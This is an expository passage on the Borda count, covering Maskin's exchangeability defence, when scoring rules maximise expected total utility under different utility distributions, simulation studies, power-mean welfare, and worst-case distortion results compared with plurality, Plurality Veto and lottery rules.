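Borda scores depend only on head-to-head votes, so the Borda count discards whatever those votes leave out. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025), an economics blog post that welcomes Maskin's article, argues that the Borda count performs well partly because it uses more information than first places or pairwise votes do. That comparison holds only for first places.

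Maskin's inequality also applies to only one voter at a time, while a sum of utilities requires comparisons between voters. If we multiply all of one voter's utilities by 1,000, their distribution is still exchangeable and the inequality still holds. We therefore can't use it to tell whether Ann's two-place gap is larger than Ben's one-place gap. If one group has more at stake, as in the earlier case of the nine voters, the Borda winner can be the wrong choice for a utilitarian even when each voter's steps between adjacent places are equal.

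Maskin acknowledges that the Borda count implies a way of comparing people: one voter who ranks x two places above y exactly offsets two voters who each rank y one place above x. He notes that none of his axioms mentions such comparisons, and calls them "an emergent property of the joint imposition of the axioms". This describes the mathematics fairly, but it gives no reason to think the comparisons are correct.

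Exchangeability becomes doubtful once we know what the alternatives are. Suppose a town can build a hospital, a green clinic or a blue clinic, and the clinics differ only in colour. A resident gets a utility of 10 from the hospital and about 5 from either clinic, so the gap between the hospital and the blue clinic is about 5 however the resident ranks the two clinics. The green clinic's position is evidence only about the resident's taste in colours, but the Borda count gives the hospital a two-point lead over the blue clinic if the green clinic comes second and a one-point lead if it comes last.

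Maskin answers that society may choose its rule long before it knows what it will use the rule for. At that stage no one can say which alternative will be the hospital and which the clinics, so every assignment of names is equally likely and exchangeability holds. In the example, neighbours in the resident's ranking differ by about 5 if they are the hospital and a clinic, and by almost nothing if they are the two clinics. For a spectator who doesn't know which alternative is which, neighbours therefore differ by about 2.5 on average, while first and last place differ by about 5. The difference is likely to be larger when another alternative is ranked between the two, because the spectator then knows that they aren't the near-identical clinics.

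This argument works well for someone writing a constitution, who needs one rule for many unknown decisions. It is weaker for a planner comparing the hospital with the clinics, who has no reason to ignore which is which. Maskin says even people who would exclude intensity of preference from elections should accept that it is central to much of welfare economics, where the alternatives are policies. But a planner evaluating policies usually knows what they are, so the ignorance that justifies exchangeability is hardest to defend in welfare economics, where Maskin thinks intensity matters most.

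## When does the Borda count maximise expected total utility?

Maskin's exchangeability argument shows that two alternatives are probably further apart in utility if a voter ranks a third one between them. To assign points to the alternatives, we also need to know how much further apart they are, which depends on the distribution of voters' utilities. For any distribution, we can work out which points maximise expected total utility. These points are equally spaced, as in the Borda count, only for some distributions.

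### Points as expected utilities

The main result assumes that every voter's utilities come from the same neutral distribution, which treats all the alternatives alike, as Maskin's exchangeable one does. It also assumes that voters are independent, so Ann's utilities give no information about Ben's. One voter's utilities from different alternatives may still be related, since some people may like everything on the list.

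Suppose we learn that a voter's utilities, from highest to lowest, are 9, 6 and 1, but not which alternative has which. Neutrality makes all six rankings equally likely, whatever the three utilities are, so the ranking is independent of the sorted list. If the voter ranks x second, our best estimate of the voter's utility from x is therefore the average second-highest utility in the whole distribution, whichever alternative x is and however the voter orders the others.

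Let U(k) be a voter's k-th highest utility, and let n(k, x) be the number of voters who put x in place k. Because voters are independent, other people's ballots don't change the estimate for any one voter. Given all the ballots, the expected total utility from x is then

Σₖ n(k, x) × E[U(k)].

The scoring rule that gives E[U(k)] points for place k always chooses an alternative with the highest expected total utility, so no rule that uses only rankings can do better on any profile, however many voters there are.

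*Optimal Social Choice Functions* (Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2012) proved the theorem in this form using Young's axioms. When two electorates merge, their expected totals add, so the best rule satisfies reinforcement. It also satisfies anonymity, neutrality and continuity, and by Young's theorem only scoring rules satisfy all four. The proof also implies that, within this model, a cycle is a real tie, which some Condorcet supporters deny. The six ballots in the earlier cycle add the same expected utility to all three alternatives, so the alternative that was best for the other nine voters is still best.

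### Which distributions give equal steps?

Suppose each utility is drawn independently and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A voter's utilities for m alternatives cut this interval into m + 1 pieces, each with an expected length of 1/(m + 1). To see why, place m + 1 points at random on a circle with a circumference of 1. By symmetry, the gaps between neighbouring points all have the same expected length. Cutting the circle at one of the points and straightening it gives the interval from 0 to 1, with the other m points as the utilities. The expected utilities are therefore equally spaced. With three alternatives, for example, they are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Borda scores are also equally spaced, so the Borda count maximises expected total utility.

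The exponential distribution, in which low utilities are common and high ones are rare but have no upper limit, gives a different answer. If the average is 1, the lowest of three utilities averages 1/3, the middle one 1/2 more, and the highest another 1 above that. The expected utilities of the first, second and third choices are therefore 11/6, 5/6 and 1/3. Rescaled so that first place earns 1 and last place 0, the points are 1, 1/3 and 0.

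In the nine-voter profile, b wins only if a middle place is worth more than 3/7 of a first place. The two distributions fall on either side of this threshold, and the expected totals are:

| Distribution of utilities | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 4.75 | 5 | 3.75 |
| Exponential with average 1 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 7 |

So two utilitarian planners with the same ballots should choose differently if they disagree about how utilities usually vary.

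Apesteguia, Ballester and Ferrer (2011), in *On the Justice of Decision Rules*, had already proved a version of the theorem in which all of a voter's utilities are independent draws. They also show that if high utilities are more common than low ones, the steps in points between the lower places should be larger, because a voter's favourites tend to be close together in utility and the worst alternatives far apart. The extreme case is veto, which gives one point for every place except the last. If low utilities are more common, the upper steps should be larger, and the extreme case is plurality rule.

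The table gives the best points for each place when utilities are drawn independently from one of several distributions, again with 1 for first place and 0 for last. The reversed exponential is the mirror image of the exponential, so most alternatives are good and a few are terrible.

| Distribution | Three alternatives | Four alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 |
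| Normal | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.64, 0.36, 0 |
| Close to 0 or close to 1, with equal probability | 1, 0.5, 0 | 1, 0.71, 0.29, 0 |
| Exponential | 1, 0.33, 0 | 1, 0.45, 0.18, 0 |
| Reversed exponential | 1, 0.67, 0 | 1, 0.82, 0.55, 0 |

With three alternatives, any symmetric distribution of utilities leads to the Borda count, because the middle utility is on average halfway between the other two. With four, symmetry no longer guarantees equal steps between the expected utilities. Under a normal distribution, most utilities lie near the average, so the step between the two middle alternatives is smaller than the other two steps. Suppose one voter ranks x first and y second, and another ranks y second and x third. The Borda count ties x and y, but points based on a normal distribution, scaled from 0 for last place to 1 for first, put x ahead by 1.36 to 1.29.

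The third row, where voters find every alternative either very good or very bad, has its largest step in the middle. It uses the points of binomial voting, which Gonczarowski and colleagues proposed in 2023. Binomial voting gives place k as many points as there are ways of choosing at least k of the m alternatives, which is 15, 11, 5 and 1 when there are four. If each alternative is equally likely to be good or bad, a voter's second choice is good whenever at least two of the four are. This happens in 11 of the 16 possible cases, so the second choice has an expected utility of about 11/16. Armstrong and Mattei report in *Optimal Voting* (2026) that binomial voting approximately maximises the utilitarian sum.

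Neutrality alone allows very unequal steps in expected utility from one rank to the next. Suppose every voter loves one alternative and finds the rest almost worthless, and each alternative is equally likely to be the favourite. The distribution is neutral, but the points that maximise expected total utility are those of plurality rule. Borda's claim that we have no reason to place the middle alternative nearer to one end is therefore an assumption beyond neutrality.

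### How much do the points matter?

The earliest work on this question, Weber's *Comparison of Public Choice Systems* (1978), compared voting rules by their "effectiveness". A rule scores 0 per cent if it does no better than picking a winner at random, and 100 per cent if it always picks the alternative with the largest utility sum. Weber assumed that all utilities were independent and uniformly distributed, and showed that the Borda count is the most effective scoring rule as the electorate grows. Boutilier and colleagues later removed the restrictions to scoring rules and large electorates, but they maximised expected total utility rather than effectiveness.

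In a large electorate with uniform utilities, the effectiveness of the Borda count is √(m/(m + 1)) and that of plurality rule is √(3m)/(m + 1).

| Alternatives | Borda count | Plurality rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 82% |
| 3 | 87% | 75% |
| 5 | 91% | 65% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% |
| 20 | 98% | 37% |

With two alternatives, the Borda count and plurality rule are both simple majority voting. The Borda count does better with more alternatives because a longer ranking contains more information about utilities, while plurality rule uses only each voter's first choice. Weber concludes that with many alternatives the Borda count is essentially as effective as any voting system can be.

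The Borda count also does well under some distributions for which it isn't optimal. In a large electorate, the share of the best scoring rule's gain that another scoring rule achieves equals the correlation between the two rules' points. With four alternatives and normal utilities, the Borda count loses less than 0.1 per cent of the best rule's gain. With exponential utilities, it achieves 98 per cent of that gain for three alternatives and 93 per cent for ten, while plurality rule achieves 94 and 76 per cent. This is a better argument for the Borda count than its exact optimality under a uniform distribution, since few people would believe that utilities are exactly uniform. But these figures are averages over many elections, and the best rule may still reverse the Borda count's result in a particular election, as it does in the example with nine voters.

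Boutilier and colleagues tested the Borda count on 1,000 random profiles of uniformly distributed utilities for each of several election sizes, with 3 to 20 alternatives and 50 or 100 voters. The best alternative's total exceeded the Borda winner's by well under 1 per cent on average, and never by more than 10 per cent. These figures are less impressive than they look, because with 100 voters every alternative's total is close to 50. The best total exceeds that of a randomly chosen alternative by only about 5 per cent with three alternatives and 11 per cent with 20.

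Their second test used joke ratings from the website Jester. They took the eight jokes with the most ratings and the 50,699 users who rated all eight, and treated the ratings as utilities. A computer then searched for the points that gave the largest utility sums in 100 sample electorates of 100 users each. Rescaled, these points were 1, 0.6, 0.56, 0.52, 0.48, 0.44, 0.4 and 0, with large steps at both ends and small ones between.

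In 406 other groups of 100 users, the best joke's total exceeded the winner's by less than 0.9 per cent on average, both under these points and under the Borda count. The Borda count did slightly better, because the search had fitted the points too closely to its small sample. Giving one point to each of a voter's top three jokes was somewhat worse, at 1.13 per cent. So the Borda count's equal steps can work well even when voters' utilities don't fall in equal steps. But the test assumes that a rating of 5 means the same amount of enjoyment to everyone.

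### Spatial simulations and large electorates

The assumption that utilities are independent fits politics poorly, because people who like one candidate tend to like similar ones. Computer simulations can drop this assumption. In 1983, Robert Bordley simulated elections under a wider range of utility distributions. According to Apesteguia and colleagues, he also found that other rules can outperform plurality rule on utilitarian grounds.

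Merrill's *A comparison of efficiency of multicandidate electoral systems* (1984) also used spatial models, in which voters and candidates have positions on one or more issues and a voter's utility from a candidate falls with the distance between them. Merrill varied the numbers of voters, candidates and issues, the correlations between issues, and how widely the candidates were spread relative to the voters. The Borda count, Black's rule and Coombs's method (which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the most last places) did well both at choosing Condorcet winners and at producing high total utility. Plurality rule did badly, and approval voting and runoffs were in between.

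Merrill rescaled each voter's utilities before adding them, so his standard was closer to relative utilitarianism than to the plain sum. His results support the Borda count over plurality rule, but they do not show a clear difference between it and the better majority methods. In 2025, Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit reached a similar conclusion after simulating 36 voting methods in a spatial model with many more settings. Condorcet methods and the Borda count produced the highest expected utility, well ahead of plurality rule and instant-runoff voting.

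Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, gives a theoretical reason why so many rules succeed. If a population is large enough and meets certain statistical conditions, a planner can often estimate the utilitarian sum accurately, even from very noisy information about utilities and how they compare between people. The Borda count will then often select an alternative that maximises total utility or comes close, as will approval voting, relative utilitarianism and any rule that always elects the Condorcet winner.

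In the table of effectiveness, the Borda count stays at 87 per cent for three alternatives however large the electorate is, because under a neutral distribution every alternative has the same average utility in the long run. The totals differ only by chance, and these differences are similar in size to the errors in estimating utilities from ranks. If one alternative has a higher average utility than the others, and the errors are independent and do not favour any alternative, its lead grows in proportion to the number of voters while the errors grow only with the square root of that number, so the lead eventually exceeds them. A large electorate then makes the choice between reasonable rules less important.

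### Other measures of welfare

A planner may care about more than the sum. Armstrong and Mattei extend the theorem to power means, a family of welfare measures that runs from the utility of the worst-off person to that of the best-off. For n people with positive utilities, the power mean with exponent p is

((u₁ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is average utility, which ranks alternatives the same way as the utilitarian sum. As p approaches 0, it becomes Nash welfare, the n-th root of the product of everyone's utilities, which favours equality because one very low utility greatly lowers the product. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the worst-off person counts, and as p rises towards infinity, only the best-off does.

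Armstrong and Mattei prove that, for any finite p, a scoring rule is the best rule in the limit of a large electorate, in the sense that its shortfall from the highest achievable welfare becomes negligible compared with the shortfall from picking a winner at random. The points for place k are the expected value of (U(k)ᵖ − 1)/p, or of log U(k) when p is 0. The proof uses the fact that one voter among many has little effect on the mean, so welfare is nearly a sum of separate terms, one per voter.

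For Nash welfare there are also exact points for any number of voters, n × log E[U(k)^(1/n)], because the expected value of a product of independent terms is the product of their expected values. With nine voters and three alternatives, a middle place is worth the following fraction of a first place:

| Distribution of utilities | Utilitarian sum | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
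| Exponential | 0.33 | 0.58 |

Nash welfare makes it more important to avoid last places, so middle places earn more points. Of these four combinations, only exponential utilities with the utilitarian sum favour a in the nine-voter profile, and the other three favour b. A Borda winner may therefore be the right choice for someone who cares about equality but the wrong one for a utilitarian who assumes the same distribution of utilities.

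As the electorate grows, the best scoring rule approaches veto if the planner cares only about the worst-off person, and plurality rule if the planner cares only about the best-off. With many voters, the person who gets the least from x almost always ranks x last. The more people rank x last, the more likely it is that one of them gets very low utility from it, so a planner who cares only about the worst-off should choose the alternative with the fewest last places. These results require independent draws of utility and some mild conditions on the ends of the distribution.

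In smaller electorates, the best rule for the worst-off person is generally not a scoring rule, but Apesteguia and colleagues approximate it with one. With three alternatives and uniformly distributed utilities, this approximation makes a middle place worth 0.75, while their approximation for the best-off person makes it worth 0.25.

Armstrong and Mattei also consider rules that pick the winner by lottery, giving each alternative a chance proportional to its points. Under the same assumptions about utilities, plurality points are then best for every power mean, even if utilities are uniform. Any points for lower places would move probability from voters' first choices to alternatives with lower expected welfare. These lotteries do much worse than rules that elect the alternative with the highest score.

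Their experiments with 100 voters and 20 alternatives go beyond the theorem. In one set, most voters agree that some alternatives are better than others, which violates neutrality. The best points keep roughly the predicted shape when the differences in quality are small and depart from it as the differences grow. When the differences are large, however, every standard rule except veto performs close to the optimum.

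In another set, voters and alternatives have random positions in space, and utility falls with distance. The best points to award often differ quite a lot from the predicted ones. But when the positions are spread evenly over a line, a square or a cube, the Borda count does almost exactly as well as the best points the computer could find, for every welfare measure tested. Armstrong and Mattei suggest that it may be exactly optimal in these cases, though no theorem yet explains this. The search covered only scoring rules, so a rule that used the rankings in another way might do better.

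### When the assumptions fail

Nine households are choosing a site for a school on a 10-kilometre road. Five live in village a at one end, two in village b, 8 kilometres along, and two in village c at the other end. Each household ranks the sites from nearest to farthest, which gives the familiar nine-voter profile. The total distance from home to school is 36 kilometres if the school is in a, 44 if it is in b and 54 if it is in c. If every household's utility falls with distance at the same constant rate, total utility is highest with the school in a, but the Borda count chooses b.

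The derivation fails here because the voters' utilities aren't independent. The two households in b rank c above a, so b is closer to c than to a. For the five households in a, b is therefore more than halfway from their best outcome to their worst. A planner who knows about the road can infer this from other people's ballots, but the theorem assumes that one voter's ballot is never evidence about another voter's utilities. A scoring rule gives b the same number of points from the five households wherever b is.

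Some correlations between voters' utilities leave the Borda count optimal but make its choice riskier. Suppose that either everyone finds their second choice nearly as good as their first, or everyone finds it nearly as bad as their last. If the two cases are equally likely and the ballots give no evidence of which holds, each second choice is still worth half a first choice in expectation, so the Borda count is still optimal. But everyone's utilities deviate from the estimate in the same direction, so adding voters does not average the errors away. Political polarisation can have this effect when voters on each side share the same reasons for their ranking.

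Neutrality fails when the planner knows what the alternatives are, as with the hospital and the two clinics. If voters remain independent and share one distribution, the best rule still scores each alternative by adding up each voter's expected utility from it, given that voter's whole ranking. This expected utility can depend on which alternative it is as well as on its place in the ranking, so the rule is no longer a scoring rule.

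Ballots can be evidence against neutrality. If voters are independent and the distribution is neutral, each voter is equally likely to have any ranking. This assumption is known as impartial culture, and Boutilier and colleagues call it unrealistic. With 1,000 voters and three alternatives, each alternative should get about 333 first places, and the chance that any of them gets 400 or more is below one in 10,000. Real elections often produce larger differences. The theorem still identifies the best choice for such a profile if the theorem's assumptions are true, but the profile is good reason to doubt them.

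The remaining assumption is that everyone's utilities come from the same distribution, which places all voters on one scale before anyone votes. Nitzan and Nitzan, in *Balancing Democracy*, object that scoring rules attribute comparable utilities to voters in "a particular arbitrary form" and assume that everyone shares them. The theorem partly answers the first objection, because the points are now expected utilities, which evidence could support. The second objection still applies, since any evidence about the distribution must already be on a scale that is comparable between people.

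Voters can share a distribution even if some have more at stake than others. Suppose half of all voters have utilities that range from 0 to 2 and the other half from 0 to 1, and the width of a voter's range is unrelated to their ranking. If the planner can't tell which half a voter belongs to, each rank has the same expected utility on every ballot. These expected utilities are evenly spaced, so the Borda count remains optimal.

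But if the planner knows that the five majority voters have the wider range, the best rule counts their ballots twice and chooses a instead of b. Anonymity then conflicts with maximising total utility. This conflict is likely in practice because the people with the most at stake often rank the alternatives alike. If a policy would close a village's only clinic, the villagers who depend on the clinic will probably all rank the policy last, and they would lose far more from it than most of its supporters would gain.

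## How badly can the Borda count go wrong?

The Borda count maximises expected total utility under some distributions of utilities, but a planner who doesn't know the distribution may want a guarantee that holds for any utilities. Computer scientists measure such guarantees by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest total utility that any alternative provides to the total utility of the alternative that the rule elects. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to a 2006 paper by Procaccia and Rosenschein.

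If a rule f elects f(R) when the voters' rankings are R, its distortion is

sup [ maxₓ Σᵢ u(x, i) ] / [ Σᵢ u(f(R), i) ].

Here "sup" means the least upper bound over all permitted utility profiles, and R is the profile of rankings that the utilities produce. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always picks an alternative with the largest sum of utilities, while a distortion of 4 means that the winner's sum is always at least a quarter of the largest.

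### Giving every voter the same total

With no limit on utilities, every deterministic rule (one that doesn't use chance) has infinite distortion, because the losing side may have far more at stake. The usual remedy is to assume that each voter's utilities are non-negative and sum to one. Gkatzelis, Latifian and Shah (2023) argue in *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* that this assumption treats voters fairly by putting them on the same scale and makes finite guarantees possible.

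This normalisation, like the rescaling in relative utilitarianism, removes differences in how much people have at stake, but the two scales differ. If a voter likes five of ten alternatives equally and cares nothing for the rest, each of the five has a utility of 1/5 when utilities must sum to one, but 1 when they must run from 0 to 1.

In the nine-voter profile, the Borda count elects b. The worst case is that the five majority voters care only about a, the two who rank c first care only about c, and the two who rank b first are indifferent between all three. Total utility is then 5⅔ for a and ⅔ for b, a ratio of 8.5. If a wins instead, the worst case is that the five are indifferent, the two who rank b first care only about b, and the two who rank c first like b and c equally. Total utility is then 1⅔ for a and 4⅔ for b, a ratio of 2.8. A planner who wants to limit the worst-case ratio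 should therefore elect a, the Condorcet winner.

### A winner that nobody values

With four alternatives, the ratio can be infinite. Take two voters:

| Voter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b | d | c |
| 2 | c | b | d | a |

The Borda scores are 4 for b, 3 each for a and c, and 2 for d. Suppose each voter gets a utility of 1 from their first choice and 0 from everything else. The Borda count then elects b, which has a total utility of 0, while a and c each have a total of 1. The Borda count's distortion is therefore infinite even with the normalisation. Each voter's utilities also run from 0 to 1, so normalising to that range instead would still leave the distortion infinite.

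The Borda count can go wrong because it treats a second place as nearly as good as a first. With m alternatives, a second place earns (m − 2)/(m − 1) as many points as a first, which is two thirds when there are four alternatives and eight ninths when there are ten. But a voter's utility may drop steeply between the two places, and a ranking doesn't show this. Suppose there are ten alternatives and 100 voters, of whom 88 rank a first and b second, and 12 rank c first, b second and a last. Alternative b wins with 800 points to 792 for a. If voters care only about their first choice, the winner is an alternative that nobody wanted, even though 88 of the 100 voters wanted a.

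With three alternatives, b needs at least one first place to win outright, and one can be enough. If 50 voters rank a, b, c, another 50 rank c, b, a, and one ranks b, a, c, then b wins with 102 points to 101 for a. The sum of utilities for a can be 151 times the sum for b, and this ratio grows without limit as the two large groups grow.

An infinite ratio can exaggerate the loss, because the ratio depends on where the zero of utility lies. In the two-voter example, adding 1 to each voter's utility from every alternative changes the sums to 3 for a and 2 for b, a ratio of only 1.5. Distortion therefore requires a meaningful zero, although the utilitarian ranking does not. The difference between the two sums, called regret, doesn't depend on the zero. It is still 88 in the example with 100 voters, where the largest possible sum is 100.

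### How other rules compare

Plurality rule, which did badly in the simulations of average welfare, has a distortion of at most m² under the same normalisation. With n voters, the plurality winner has at least n/m first places, and a first choice is worth at least 1/m to the voter, so the winner's sum is at least n/m². No alternative has a sum above n. The normalisation helps plurality rule because it sets a minimum value for a voter's first choice, whereas a second choice can be worth nothing.

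No deterministic rule can do much better than plurality rule. Suppose there are 80 voters and ten alternatives. Eight of the alternatives are each ranked first by ten voters, and the other two, y and z, are ranked first by nobody. In each group of ten voters, five rank y second and z third, and five rank z second and y third. The Borda count elects y or z, which tie, and both may be worthless to everyone. If a rule instead elects one of the other eight, say x, its ten supporters may value all ten alternatives equally, at 0.1 each. Of the other 70 voters, the 35 who rank y second may value it as much as their first choice, at 0.5 each, while the rest value only their first choices. The values then sum to 1 for x and 18.5 for y. Examples of this kind show that the best deterministic guarantee grows in proportion to m², as plurality rule's does.

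Lotteries do better, if we judge them by the expected sum. Boutilier and colleagues propose a randomised harmonic rule, which gives 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. Half the time it picks an alternative with equal probability, and half the time it picks one with probability proportional to its points. The points a voter gives an alternative are an upper limit on its utility to that voter. If a voter ranks x in place k, the voter's top k alternatives are each worth at least as much as x, and together they are worth at most 1, so x is worth at most 1/k.

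The guarantee follows from two cases. An alternative with a high harmonic score has a good chance of winning. One with a low score can't have a large utilitarian sum, so a completely random choice doesn't lose much by comparison. Balancing the two cases gives a distortion of at most 2√(m(ln m + 1)).

*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) improves on this with the stable lottery rule. Half the time, this rule also chooses an alternative completely at random. Otherwise it draws a committee of about √m alternatives and picks one member at random. The committee is drawn so that, for any alternative, the expected share of voters who prefer it to every member is at most about 1/√m. On average, therefore, most voters like some member at least as much as the best alternative.

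| Rule | Upper bound on distortion | With 100 alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | None | None |
| Plurality rule | m² | 10,000 |
| Completely random choice | m | 100 |
| Randomised harmonic rule | 2√(m(ln m + 1)) | 47 |
| Stable lottery rule | 2√m | 20 |

Boutilier and colleagues prove that no lottery can guarantee a distortion below √m/3, so the stable lottery rule is optimal up to a constant factor. But a town would be unlikely to choose a policy by either of the last two rules, because if 99 of the 100 alternatives are terrible, each rule picks a terrible one at least 49.5 per cent of the time. Ebadian and colleagues point out that the probabilities can also be shares of a budget, which makes the guarantee more attractive where a group can divide its money between projects.

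### When cost is distance

A second line of research drops the normalisation and instead treats voters and alternatives as points in an unknown space. The distance between a voter and an alternative measures how bad that alternative is for the voter. The distances need only satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that a direct route is never longer than a detour. Distortion is now the winner's total distance from all voters divided by the lowest such total for any alternative.

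Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl proved in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences* (2015) that the Borda count has a distortion of exactly 2m − 1 in this model. To see why it can't be higher, suppose the Borda count elects w, the best alternative is o, and k of the n voters prefer w to o. Each of these k voters gives w at most m − 1 more points than o, and each of the others gives it at least one fewer. Since w wins, k(m − 1) ≥ n − k, so k is at least n/m. Let d be the distance between w and o. The k voters are at least as far from o as from w, so each is at least d/2 from o, and the total distance from all voters to o is at least kd/2. Choosing w instead of o adds nothing to the distance for these k voters and at most d for each of the others. The ratio of the two totals is therefore at most 1 + 2(n − k)/k, which is at most 2m − 1 because k is at least n/m.

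Suppose five villages lie at the ends of five one-kilometre roads that meet at a crossroads. Three households live in village x and one lives at the crossroads, and they are choosing a village for a library. The three in x rank x first and w second. The household at the crossroads is almost equally far from all five villages, but it ranks w first and x last because of a few metres' difference. The Borda count chooses w by 13 points to 12. The households must then travel 7 kilometres in total, compared with 1 if the library were in x. For each extra empty village, one more household could live in x and the Borda count would still choose w.

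Here too the ratio depends on the zero point. If each household's utility is 10 minus its distance from the library, the sums are 39 for x and 33 for w, so w achieves 85 per cent of the best sum even though its total distance is seven times as large.

No deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. Suppose half the voters prefer x to w, half prefer w to x, and the rule elects w. The first half may live exactly at x, and the second half almost midway between x and w. If x and w are two kilometres apart, the first half live 2 km from w and 0 km from x, while the second half live about 1 km from each. The total distance to w is then about three times the total distance to x.

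Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl conjectured that some rule achieves 3, but they could prove only 5, for Copeland's method. Munagala and Wang lowered this to 4.236 in 2019, and Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah reached 3 in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020). Kizilkaya and Kempe then found a much simpler rule with the same guarantee, called Plurality Veto. Each alternative starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. The voters then take turns removing a point from the alternative they like least among those that still have points, and the last alternative with a point wins. This rule puts the library in x, and in the nine-voter profile it elects a.

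The proof is short. Pair each voter v with the voter u whose first-place point v removes, and let the last voter remove the winner's final point. The winner w still had a point when v chose, so v is at least as close to w as to u's first choice, t. If o is the best alternative and d is distance, then

d(v, w) ≤ d(v, t) ≤ d(v, o) + d(o, u) + d(u, t) ≤ d(v, o) + 2d(u, o).

The last step holds because u is at least as close to t as to o. Every voter appears once as v and once as u, so adding up all the pairs shows that the voters' total distance to w is at most three times their total distance to o.

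Changing the Borda count's points would not produce such a guarantee. Skowron and Elkind show that the distortion of every scoring rule grows without limit as the number of alternatives, m, increases, at least as fast as √(ln m).

Lotteries can achieve a distortion below 3. Their best known distortion was 2.753 for about three years, then fell to 2.5 in 2026. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, have since lowered it to 2.1248, and no lottery can do better than 2.1126. They also note that a rule that uses only head-to-head totals can't get below 3, even if it is randomized. This applies to every lottery based on Borda scores.

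A lottery over many alternatives may be hard to defend in public, so Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, ask whether two are enough. They prove that some lottery over two alternatives always achieves metric distortion below 3, but the improvement they guarantee is far too small to matter in practice. No such lottery can guarantee distortion below 7/3.

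### Utilities built from attributes

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, study a model in which voters care about a limited number of attributes. Each alternative has d non-negative attributes that sum to one, such as the shares of a budget that go to health, schools and roads. Each voter assigns the d attributes weights that also sum to one, and their utility from an alternative is the weighted sum of its attributes.

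This extra structure does not help the Borda count. If each alternative consists entirely of its own separate attribute, the model is the same as the one in which utilities sum to one, so the two-voter example still applies. Some other rules benefit because their guarantees can depend on the number of attributes, d, instead of the number of alternatives, which may be far larger. A planner who knows the attributes can find the alternative with the most of each attribute and hold a plurality vote among these finalists. The distortion is then at most proportional to d³, while no deterministic rule can do better than d². The best lottery achieves √d, but the harmonic rule has no bound that depends only on d, because many copies of a bad alternative can take probability away from the good ones.

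Ge and colleagues also compute the worst-case ratio for particular sets of ballots, as in the nine-voter example above. They find that this ratio falls as the number of attributes rises, both for film ratings and for opinions about abortion, even though the theoretical lower bounds rise. They say those bounds often come from "pathological cases".

### Are the worst cases contrived?

Many researchers share this suspicion. Boutilier and colleagues call the worst-case model "certainly the least practical" of the three they study. Plurality rule ranks above the Borda count in that model, although the Borda count usually delivers more welfare in simulations. The two-voter example also requires voters who care only about their first choice to agree on which worthless alternative to rank second.

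The usual reply is that a guarantee needs no model of how voters behave. Cai and colleagues argue that a rule with low metric distortion does reasonably well in every space that fits the ballots, so it does not matter whether any particular space describes reality. This is an advantage over the average-case results, which depend on a distribution the planner may have wrong.

But these guarantees depend on assumptions about utilities, and different assumptions favor different rules. Plurality Veto is optimal when costs are distances, but its distortion grows with the number of voters if we assume only that each voter's utilities sum to one. Plurality rule is optimal under that second assumption, but its metric distortion grows with the number of alternatives. Gkatzelis and colleagues add that it can be hard to tell whether the metric assumption holds, since people choosing a site for a library,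 for example, may care whether it is on their way to work. They propose dropping alternatives with very few first-place votes and then using Plurality Veto, which gives guarantees of the best possible order in both models.

Small changes to the model can also make the Borda count much safer. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, suppose that voters make random errors when they rank alternatives. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a voter who gets g more utility from x than from y ranks x above y with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βg)), where a larger β means fewer errors. In a large electorate, the Borda count's distortion is then at most

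β(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

however many alternatives there are. If β is 5, a voter with a gap of 1 ranks the pair correctly 99 per cent of the time, and one with a gap of 0.1 does so 62 per cent of the time. The bound for the Borda count is about 5.1, while plurality rule's distortion with 100 alternatives is at least about 49.

Errors help because they make the size of a gap affect the vote totals. Suppose half of a large electorate cares only about a and the other half only about c. Voters who are indifferent between b and d now rank each above the other equally often, so b no longer gets the consistent second places that made it win. But the bound rises towards infinity as errors become rarer. The result also requires voters' errors to be independent. If indifferent voters all copy their lower rankings from the same party leaflet, b can win again.

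The metric results are similar. *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2024) finds that the Borda count's distortion stays bounded as alternatives are added if votes are noisy enough, and grows if they are not. *On the Distortion of Voting with Multiple Representative Candidates* (2017) finds a constant bound without any noise if the candidates are a random sample of the voters. This condition excludes the library example, where four of the five villages are empty. Plurality rule and veto have no constant bound even when this condition holds.

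The Borda count also does better when voters care about one another. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) shows that if every voter gives a weight of at least γ to other people's welfare when ranking m alternatives, the distortion is at most m(1 − γ)/γ + 1. With four alternatives and a weight of one half, the bound is 5. In the two-voter example, the first voter would now rank c above b because c is good for the second voter, and the second would rank a above b for the same kind of reason, so b would no longer win.

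So the infinite distortion is a poor forecast of how the Borda count will perform, but it shows that a planner can't rule out a disaster from the ballots alone. This matters less if the planner has other reasons to think that second choices are worth something, as they usually are when friends vote on where to eat. But if the vote is between one treatment that works and nine that don't, a second place may be worth nothing, and the planner should not count it as eight ninths of a first.

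### Scoring other rules by the Borda count

Le Breton and Truchon (1997), in *A Borda measure for social choice functions*, instead treat the Borda score as the standard and ask how far other rules fall short of it. For each preference profile, they divide the best Borda score among a rule's winners by the Borda winner's score. The rule's measure is the lowest such ratio over all profiles.

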